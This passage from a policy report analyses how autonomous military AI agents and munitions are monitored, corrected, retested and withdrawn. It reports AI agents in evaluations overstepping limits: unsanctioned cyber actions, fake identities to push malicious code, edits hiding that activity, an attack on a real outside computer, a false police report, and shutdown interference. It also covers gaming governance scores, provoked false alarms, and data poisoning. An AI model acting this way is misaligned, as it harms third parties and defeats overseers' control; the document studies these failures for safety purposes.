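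With the lenient target, the measure misses the failure it is meant to detect. It reads 0.67, above the alert threshold of 0.6, although the drone has carried out less than half of its order. Sahoo attributes the score's fall to 0.58 to the absorbed correction, but 0.58 is the value of the belief measure. If the belief measure had stayed at 0.64, the score would also have been 0.64 and the drones would have kept their full autonomy. A drone that disobeys without a large belief gap could therefore escape restriction.

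Group coherence also stays at 1.0 throughout. It is supposed to count only drones that follow their last confirmed orders, so it should have fallen to 0.875 with one of the eight drones disobeying.

A bigger problem comes from including the irreversibility budget in the minimum, because normal use of the budget then lowers the score. A drone with a budget of 5 moves to the elevated level after using 1 and to the restricted level after using more than 2, even if every other measure is perfect. The budget's own alert is set to sound after 3.5, but the restriction always comes first. No single action uses more than 1, so a drone that has used 2 can reach at most 3 before the restriction applies. A commander who grants a budget of 5 is in practice granting about 2.

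The recovery at minute 45 is also inconsistent with the figures given. The drone had spent 1.45 by minute 33, giving a score of 0.71, and total spending can't go down. For the score to reach 0.86, the commander would have had to raise the budget from 5 to at least 10.4. Sahoo allows commanders to top up budgets, but the description of the scenario doesn't include a top-up.

Synchronisation has a milder version of the same problem. It stays at the normal level for a full 15 minutes between checkpoints only if the maximum time in the formula is more than 75 minutes.

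Most of this can be fixed. Sahoo could use one target for corrections and take the budget out of the minimum, since the agent already has to stop and ask when the budget runs out. Choosing the thresholds is harder. Sahoo accepts that the measures need calibrating and suggests starting with AgentBench and ToolEmu, two existing test suites for AI agents. Those could show how reliably the measures detect a disobedient agent in simulation, but not whether 0.6 is the right place to restrict a drone over a village, because that depends on how much harm a mistake there would do.

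Sahoo also acknowledges that the dashboard adds to the operator's work, and suggests that AI could handle routine monitoring. An operator busy with eight munitions has little time for six measures and extra checkpoints. An AI monitor would help, as long as it doesn't get its information about the battlefield from the agent it is monitoring.

### Provoking false alarms

Using a score to cut an agent's autonomy also gives the enemy something to attack. Sahoo calls such an attack "denial-of-governance". An enemy could feed in odd data to lower the measures, fake evidence that a good sensor is compromised so that the commander wipes accurate information, or make healthy drones look suspicious so that the group isolates them.

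Jamming is even simpler, because the agent's authorisation in effect expires in stages without checkpoints. An agent that misses a checkpoint must limit itself to reversible actions, so if checkpoints are every 15 minutes, an enemy who jams the link can halt all attacks within 15 minutes. If the jamming continues and the maximum time is 80 minutes, the agent reaches the minimal level after 48 minutes without a checkpoint and the safe state after 64.

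In the river scenario, the false data restrict eight drones for about five minutes. This does little harm to a surveillance mission, because watching a river is reversible. The same restriction would stop a strike mission from attacking, which might be all the enemy wanted.

Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds at random within approved limits, keeping them secret, and including such attacks in tests. Secrecy would help against an enemy who wants to manipulate an agent without setting off an alert, since that requires knowing the threshold. It helps much less against one who wants to set off the alert and can send more false data until it does. Sahoo says the problem still needs to be analyzed using game theory. Until then, a commander could require a second, independent sign of trouble before restricting agents whose inaction would cost lives, such as those defending a ship.

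### Civilian agents that exceeded their instructions

Evidence about real agents comes mostly from AI companies and their evaluators. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that many of the results may well be evidence against widespread resistance.

In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

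The agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI can't say how far the agents reasoned as if the events were real.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came only on the morning of 28 July. Staff contained the incident within an hour of that alert. AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic afterwards, since nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. A technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, said that detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI now plans live monitoring that can block actions. Anthropic's *Improving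 our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar monitor, which blocks attempts to escape a test before they run, ends the task and alerts a human.

Nobody had told AISI's agents to stay away from real people, and no agent had to respond to a correction. The case therefore shows agents going beyond their task rather than accepting a correction and then not following it.

ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese trade-press report on findings that Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes a smaller incident that is closer to this kind of failure. Someone had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in an online form without submitting it. The model submitted it anyway because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow. An operator would see the same result from a disobedient agent. Better knowledge of the website would have prevented this mistake,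 but it may not help with an agent that accepts corrections without following them, because that agent may already understand its surroundings.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false witness report about a murder. ITmedia adds that the police system treated the report as spam, so it never reached investigators. A false sighting in a military database could do more damage, because other agents might use it to choose targets.

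In another case that resembles belief resistance, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a hacking exercise in January 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model got online although its instructions said it had no internet access, and it appeared to believe that the computer was part of the exercise. It considered that the computer might belong to an outsider in only 1% of its reasoning steps, and it never gave this as the likely explanation when Anthropic questioned it later. The case shows a persistent false belief, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded to an order, because nobody tried to correct it during the attack.

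Before the attack, the model had accidentally broken its intended target and had tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise. It then looked for other ways to finish.

### What carries over to military agents

AISI's percentages don't apply to military agents, because its agents were attempting cyberattacks with their safeguards off, and some had instructions that wrongly implied there was no permitted solution. A logistics agent with a feasible task might never behave this way. But AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and an enemy works hard to make a military task impossible. If every launcher is hidden under a roof, an agent that must find one might lower its standards for what counts as one.

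A military agent therefore needs a permitted way to give up, which the Opus 4.6 model lacked. For example, "No launcher found" has to count as an acceptable result. Eurasia Review also recommends testing agents on tasks that they can finish only by exceeding their permissions, and failing any agent that finishes one.

The safeguards are harder to transfer to weapons. A civilian developer can block almost every cyberattack, but a weapon's filter has to permit the attacks the commander authorised and stop the rest. AISI also benefited from a human maintainer who refused the malicious code. An artillery crew that receives coordinates from an agent could likewise refuse to fire, but there would be no crew to refuse if the agent sent its orders directly to the munition.

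AISI took an hour to get from alert to containment, which was quick for an investigation of computer systems but longer than the entire hypothetical 40-minute mission. AISI also controlled the machines its agents ran on, whereas a commander may be trying to stop an agent through a jammed link.

None of these cases shows a military agent accepting a correction and then failing to follow it, so they can't tell us how common the failure would be. An army could test for it before buying an agent by running the same simulated mission twice, once with a correction and once without, and comparing which vehicles the agent attacks. If the correction puts the quarry off limits and the agent still destroys the same cranes, it has planned around the correction. The evaluators should repeat the test with many different corrections and keep some secret from the manufacturer, which could otherwise train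 the agent to pass.

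## Using results to improve a system or withdraw it

Testing before purchase can't reveal every fault, so an armed service has to keep learning from the missions it carries out. After the invented mission, the service knows that one munition misidentified a crane as a launcher. The service can change the commander's orders, retrain the operators, correct the software or withdraw that model of munition.

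### From a wrecked crane to a new version

To investigate a strike, reviewers need the image the munition classified, the match score and the software's version number. The munition must transmit these before impact, which destroys anything stored on board. Reviewers compare this record with the neighbouring munition's video and establish that the vehicle was a crane. They then have to find the cause of the error. The training images may have included no cranes, the commander may have set the required match score too low, or dust may have hidden the crane's hook.

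Each cause needs a different remedy. Engineers can add pictures of cranes to the training data, the commander can raise the required match from 90% to 95%, and instructors can show operators which vehicles the software confuses. New software may take weeks but new orders take hours, so the commander might ban attacks near building sites until the new version is ready.

The revised version has to pass the tests the old one passed as well as the one it failed, because software retrained not to attack cranes may also stop attacking launchers with raised tubes. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for tests after any change, to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Before fielding a weapon, developers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

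Senior US officials have to approve most autonomous weapons again if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved before. Adding a few hundred pictures of cranes to the training data probably wouldn't require a new approval, but a longer target list might. Militarnyi's *Tracks and EW* reports that Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian-Estonian company, has extended its image-analysis software from mainly heavy equipment to more than 30 types of object. A similar change to a US weapon's targets would be hard to describe as minor.

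A careful service gives the new version to one unit first and keeps the old one ready to reinstall. Reinstalling it also means restoring the old precautions, such as the ban on attacks near building sites, because the old version can't recognise a crane. Staff then watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and the way units use it.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortened this cycle for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Someone still has to judge whether a software update is material. The memo also provides for time-limited approvals, which resemble expiring authorisations but last months instead of minutes.

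### What front-line use changed in Ukraine

The Pentagon's Maven software went through part of this cycle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, writes that Maven's image-recognition model was trained on pictures of places such as Afghanistan and was of little help when people tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine. The software was working as designed, but its training data didn't include landscapes like Ukraine's, so the remedy was to add satellite images of the country. The group takes this account from a podcast with the journalist Katrina Manson and doesn't report how much the new images helped.

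Ukraine has changed its drones in a similar way. According to a think-tank report described by Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its front-line data and put them on drones, which made hits three to four times as likely. Some of that gain comes from the drones' ability to steer themselves when jamming cuts the link, so it doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small sets of images. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly. The armed forces can also select relevant data and let companies train models on it in a protected military environment.

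Results in combat can be much worse than in tests. TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that guides a drone through the last part of its flight, hit the target in all of its first ten test launches, according to RBC-Ukraine. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade later said that roughly half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. If the true rate had been 50% in the tests too, the chance of ten hits in ten launches would have been about one in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. Conditions at the front were probably harder. About 20 brigades use the module, and United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* reports that software updates install in minutes. Either a correction or a faulty update could therefore spread quickly.

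### A model that keeps learning in service

In these cases, people changed the software and then released it. A *fixed model* classifies the same image the same way until someone installs a new version. With *continual learning*, the software also adjusts itself in response to new data after release.

Feedback loops are attractive because they are fast. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that when the Estonian company KrattWorks sent its first Ghost Dragon reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, it expected to have to rethink them after about six months. If testing and approval take three months, half of such a drone's useful life is over by the time it reaches the front.

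But a certificate applies only to the version that was tested. By the earlier formula, 299 correct identifications in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If 12 munitions learn separately in flight, they become 12 different versions, and testing each to that standard would take 3,588 trials. The munitions would have changed again by the time testers finished. Homeland Security Newswire therefore argues that certification means less the longer such a weapon learns.

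Small changes can also add up. Suppose a system has an error rate of 1% and each update makes errors 5% more frequent. The first update raises the rate to 1.05%, and testers would need about half a million trials of each version to detect that difference reliably. After 50 updates, the rate is above 11%. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one that officials approved, as well as with the previous one. They also need to keep copies of old versions so that investigators can examine the software that made a mistake.

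An enemy can influence what the software learns. Suppose the software treats a hit without a secondary explosion as a sign that the target was a decoy. The enemy parks empty lorries under striped nets, and after the munitions destroy a few, the software learns to classify targets under striped nets as decoys. The enemy then hides real launchers under the same nets.

*Data poisoning*, or corrupting the data that a model learns from, can affect a fixed model too. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that neither the operator nor the software would detect it during a mission, because the software is doing exactly what it learned to do. But engineers at least have a chance to notice the striped nets before they release an update to a fixed model.

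As far as outsiders can tell, no weapon now in use keeps changing how it recognizes targets during combat. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed people to modify and train their models for new surroundings. According to The Kyiv Independent, the usual AI on Ukraine's small attack drones is fairly simple software that keeps the drone flying toward a target the pilot has selected, even after the link fails. Homeland Security Newswire warns about weapons that learn, but says that neither the Ukrainian "Terminator" drones nor the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was adapting to battlefield data.

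As a compromise, designers could let munitions collect examples in flight and have engineers do the retraining. They could also limit learning in service to functions where a mistake does little harm, such as choosing a radio frequency.

### Retraining on unverified strikes

Engineers can reinforce a fixed model's errors if they retrain it on strikes that nobody has checked. Suppose the munitions strike 90 launchers and ten cranes, and log all 100 as launchers. If the engineers use those images as new examples of launchers, the model will be trained on ten mislabeled cranes and will probably be more confident the next time it mistakes a crane for a launcher.

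Testing won't reveal this if the test images come from the same log. A perfect model would score only 90%, because correctly identifying the ten cranes would count as ten errors. A model that labels every vehicle a launcher would score 100%. Testers who trusted the log would approve the worse model. The log also leaves out the launchers that the munitions failed to recognise and flew past, so retraining on it can't teach the model to find them.

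Engineers can avoid the problem by leaving a strike out of the training data until an independent source confirms what the munition hit. They also need test images that people labelled without seeing the software's answer. Annett and Giordano point out that checking takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save, which makes it tempting to skip. If reviewers can confirm only 30 of 100 strikes, the engineers also have less training data, and most of it may come from open ground, where checking is easy. The model would then get little training on vehicles under trees.

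### A rule for suspending a system

After months of reports, officials can always find a reason to wait for a few more. A rule agreed in advance makes that harder. Suppose a service suspends a munition after three wrong identifications in 50 engagements. If each engagement has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that the rule triggers is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ − 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹ − 1,225*p*²(1 − *p*)⁴⁸.

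The subtracted terms are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors (there are 1,225 ways to choose two engagements from 50). If reviewers notice only three in ten errors, 0.3*p* replaces *p*.

| True error rate | Chance of suspension if reviewers notice every error | Chance if they notice three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 46% | 4% |
| 10% | 89% | 19% |

If a 1% rate of wrong identifications is acceptable and a 10% rate is not, the rule works well as long as reviewers notice every error. It wrongly suspends a munition with a 1% error rate only 1.4% of the time and stops one with a 10% rate 89% of the time. When reviewers notice three in ten errors, the munition with the 10% rate has an 81% chance of staying in service. On average, it would make ten wrong identifications by the time reviewers had noticed three.

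A service that knows it misses most errors could suspend the munition after the first error it notices. This would suspend the bad munition 78% of the time, but also the good one 14% of the time. Checking more strikes is better, because it makes bad munitions easier to catch without lowering the threshold.

The rule also gives a unit that relies on the munition a reason not to look for errors. To prevent this, a service could count only engagements that someone outside the unit has checked, and let approval lapse if too few are checked. Some mistakes, such as a strike on a hospital, are serious enough that the service should suspend the munition after the first one, without waiting for a third, while investigators find the cause.

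Even with full reporting, a good munition has a 13% chance of being suspended needlessly at least once over ten successive sets of 50 engagements. A suspension should therefore start a review that may end in permanent withdrawal.

### Who can withdraw a system

The Department of Defense's directive names the three officials who must approve most autonomous weapons before fielding, but it doesn't assign anyone the duty of withdrawing them. It requires that people be able to deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour, without specifying who makes that decision. A commander can presumably stop using a weapon in one campaign while other commands continue to use it.

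Responsibility can also be split between countries. Ukraine used HX-2 strike drones that Germany paid for and Helsing made. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Ukraine stopped ordering more of them after trials at the front. Bloomberg's sources said the drones had trouble taking off and lacked some of their planned AI components. According to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks*, jamming also cut the link to operators, and the launch catapult had mechanical faults. Helsing denied the reported rate of failed take-offs and disputed several other findings. Germany planned no further order unless Ukraine formally asked for one.

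A pause in orders is also much weaker than a withdrawal. By July 2026, Ukrainian soldiers were flying HX-2s in combat, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). Helsing may have fixed the faults by then, or Ukraine may have decided that an imperfect drone was better than none.

A manufacturer that controls a system's updates has a strong position in a dispute with the armed force using it. If only the manufacturer has the code and training data, the armed force can't find the cause of a fault or reinstall an old version by itself. A contract can require the manufacturer to hand over each approved version, along with the tools to install it and read its logs.

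A system becomes harder to withdraw as forces come to depend on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that limits are easier to impose before a system is fielded, because units then come to rely on it and doctrine adapts to it. Procurement programmes also gain supporters. An official who has bought 1,000 munitions may prefer a slow repair to admitting that the purchase was a mistake, even though the money has been spent either way.

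People also lose the skills they would need without the system, as Patriot crews lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Suppose the software picks the wrong target 10% of the time and practised analysts do so 5% of the time. Withdrawing the software would halve the errors. But if the analysts' error rate rises to 15% after two years without practice, withdrawing the software would increase the errors by half, even though it has not improved. Units can avoid this loss of skill by regularly carrying out some missions without the software.

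### The US civilian-harm offices

In 2022, the Pentagon began to build civilian-harm offices that were partly responsible for noticing errors by the US armed forces. ProPublica describes a staff of about 200, some at a coordinating centre near the Pentagon and others with the regional commands. Under the plan, a report of harm would lead to an assessment of what went wrong, and the lessons would go into training.

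This loop was unfinished even before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. Slow hiring and poor oversight had delayed the work. A shared database of harm incidents was due to open that October.

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed closing or shrinking the centre. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that formally closing it would require approval from Congress. By June the Army had folded the centre into other policy offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The Army also stopped funding the database.

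In 2025, Hegseth polled senior commanders on three options for the civilian-protection program, the mildest of which was a 65% cut. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine chose the 65% cut and two asked for no cut. Central Command warned that losing the program's staff would make it more likely to misidentify targets. By the start of the war with Iran, the program had about two dozen people left across the department, a cut of nearly 90%. Central Command had one left of its 16 staff, though it had said it needed at least nine.

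In May 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from the use of 13,629 munitions. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that he also said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran, though some may not be US mistakes, since Israel was also bombing the country. But with one investigation, no one can estimate an error rate, and the threshold for a rule that requires three wrong identifications can't be met.

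The centre, which shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, has developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse the civilians and buildings around an operation, a different task from investigating a strike afterwards. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%, but that figure doesn't measure their accuracy.

Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre and follow a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2026 the Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with that policy and asked for a plan to fix this. The policy chief disagreed that a plan was needed, and the Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties.

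The partial restoration that the department was considering in August began as an April 2026 proposal by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders whom Hegseth had polled supported the proposal, according to Defense One. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that in September the US sent no delegation to a meeting on civilian harm held by an international group it had founded with the Netherlands. The Pentagon had earlier said it "remains committed" to its responsibilities for reducing such harm.

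## What policy and international talks require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, contains some of the most detailed public rules on stopping an autonomous weapon. It binds US forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Most other texts on these weapons are political commitments or treaty proposals, and the treaties in force contain little about machines that choose their own targets.

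### What the US directive requires

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems required a weapon to complete its engagements in the time its commander and operator intended. If it couldn't, it had to end the engagement or "seek" more input from an operator before continuing. The 2023 version adds limits on the geographic area and other conditions of the operation, and replaces "seek" with "obtain".

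The change from "seek" to "obtain" could matter when an enemy jams the link. A lawyer could argue that the 2012 wording let a munition continue if it had requested input and received no reply. Under the 2023 wording, it has to stop because it has not obtained input. The drafters may not have intended this difference. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

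The commander still decides what the limits are. In the invented mission, the munition that hits a crane at minute nine is within its 10 by 10 km area and 40-minute limit, so this rule does not require it to stop. The directive treats such a strike as an "unintended engagement", which developers must make acceptably rare. They don't have to minimize the risk, because a weapon that never attacked would meet that standard.

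The directive also requires controls that show the system's status and give operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. It doesn't explicitly require these controls to work after launch. Only an "operator-supervised" weapon must, by definition, let an operator end an engagement in progress. Such weapons are exempt from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, who could approve one that nobody can contact in flight.

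The directive's "governable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020, comes closest to a general duty to stop. It requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But it sets no deadline, so grounding every munition of the affected model a week later would arguably satisfy the wording, even though this would not stop the ones already in the air. The principle also applies only to AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons that use simpler sensors and rules.

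### Retesting and exceptions

The directive's rules on retesting are more specific. Besides checking that an update hasn't damaged safety features, testers have to look for new *operating states* (searching, holding fire and diving are examples of such states). If an update lets the munitions follow a moving vehicle, testers must examine that behavior. They may also have to retest the whole weapon if the update changes how it moves from one state to another. For example, an update that improves the recognition of cranes could also let a munition go straight from holding fire to diving without asking the operator.

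The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that someone will monitor it in service for changes that could cause it to fail. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides what data to collect after fielding. The directive doesn't set a minimum number of strikes to review or an error rate at which a unit must stop using the weapon.

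When there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The waiver doesn't cover the rule on time and area or the section on testing. The 2012 version expressly barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this restriction, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

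Horowitz also said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that isn't a weapon. It may therefore not cover an agent that only plans attacks, even if it covers every munition the agent directs.

### The 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Until it publishes a new version, the 2023 text is the basis for judging US policy.

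The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) aims mainly to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is controllable, meaning that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". This definition describes a feedback loop, and it covers planning software as well as weapons. But an agency can meet it without showing how quickly its people would notice a problem or the software would respond.

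The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without this rule, a company that objected to an operation could switch off its software in the middle of a battle. But the rule also prevents a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault from shutting down the affected systems on its own. An armed service could shorten the wait for approval by naming an officer who can authorize a shutdown at any hour.

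This part of the memorandum followed a dispute over the limits companies place on their software. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the chain of command accountable for the use of AI and gives outside regulators no such role.

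A law passed by Congress would be harder for the Pentagon to change. According to an Arms Control Association headline, a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 and has not published. A new chapter on the future foresees a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

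A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This statement is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes what may come later.

### Cases the US definitions don't settle

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example of how a weapon could change legal category during a mission. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. Because a person selected that formation, the drones count as semi-autonomous and don't need the senior review. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

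At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square km, three times the area of the hypothetical mission. A drone searching that circle for a tank-shaped object is hardly attacking a target that a person selected. Some of the tanks it finds may belong to another unit or to no army, such as a wreck where a family is sheltering. A clear rule would require the commander to make a new decision once the formation breaks up.

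Just Security also points out that the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. The US told other states in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. But a flexible standard makes it hard to show that anyone has broken it.

Some weapons are also semi-autonomous only because their users choose to run them that way. Just Security's example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator still decides whether it attacks. The armed force using it could remove the operator's decision by issuing new orders, without changing the hardware.

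AI agents fit the categories even less well. The directive requires the services to test AI inside a weapon for robustness and quick reprogramming, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in saying that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. That claim is closer to the truth for software that ranks targets or assigns munitions from a headquarters.

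CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. In the invented mission, the agent directing the 12 munitions would then need its own tests and, probably, its own senior approval. It would also have to end an engagement that it couldn't complete within the commander's limits. Deciding which software should count as a weapon system is difficult because maps, weather forecasts and fuel schedules all affect which targets a force attacks. A workable test might be whether the software can cause an attack on a target that no person has chosen.

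### Allied and Chinese commitments

The US launched a legally non-binding Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also says states should test a system throughout its life and, if it keeps learning in service, monitor it to confirm that its critical safety features still work. The wording is close to the Pentagon's.

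NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a similar principle of governability, under which users should be able, for example, to disengage or deactivate a system. Its reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life. The allies have committed to these principles together, but each member has to turn them into orders for its own forces.

The UK's 2022 policy on defence AI opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and "context-appropriate" human involvement throughout their life. It doesn't require a person to supervise every attack as it happens. Much of the human involvement could therefore come before launch, in the design of the weapon and the limits the commander sets.

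China comes closest to treating the lack of a stop control as a reason to ban a weapon. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks lists five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control during its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of the conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In an acceptable weapon, people can suspend the operation at any time.

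The unacceptable category is very small if a weapon must have all five features to fall into it. The ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly had no link, but nothing suggests that they were learning as they flew or attacking indiscriminately. A weapon that nobody can suspend but that attacks only tanks also fits neither of the paper's two categories. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 states calling for new law, but says China wants it to cover only the use of these weapons. Such a law would still allow states to develop and stockpile them.

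### The duty to call off an attack

The law of war already requires attackers to stop some attacks. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The US has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds all states.

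This duty depends on feedback, because a mistake has to become apparent to someone. The mistake becomes apparent if the operator sees the picture of the wrecked crane. If jamming blocks the picture, the operator has nothing to act on, and the munitions themselves have no legal duties. On a narrow reading of the duty, a state could reduce its obligations by building weapons that send nothing back.

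That reading is hard to defend because another part of the same article requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If a commander has two equally effective munitions and only one has a working link, this duty is a reason to choose the one with the link. The duty has little effect if the armed force bought only munitions without a link, since "feasible" refers to what is practical at the time.

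The protocol also requires its parties to review the legality of any new weapon they develop or acquire. It doesn't specify when a software update makes an old weapon new, so a series of small updates might never prompt a second review.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most others want. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, Russia, the US, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing talks on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. The conference instead gave a group of government experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.

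In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. Like the 2023 US directive, this list relies heavily on limits that people set before launch. The group's September 2026 report goes further by setting out what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument". These include the definition discussed earlier. The elements, including any requirements on intervention and deactivation, don't bind anyone until states put them into an instrument with legal force.

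The Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 November and closed early on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most states supported a binding text, while the US and Russia opposed it. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

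The result is a mandate for the expert group to produce an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. She called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The mandate is firmer than the one from 2021, under which the experts only had to draft possible measures. But it adds no duty to stop, monitor or retest a weapon in the meantime.

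Nakamitsu was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules. A similar lack of review could weaken a future agreement on autonomous weapons. If states never examine how a rule works in practice, they won't learn that it has failed until civilians are harmed and someone outside the armed forces finds out.

### Is a treaty necessary?

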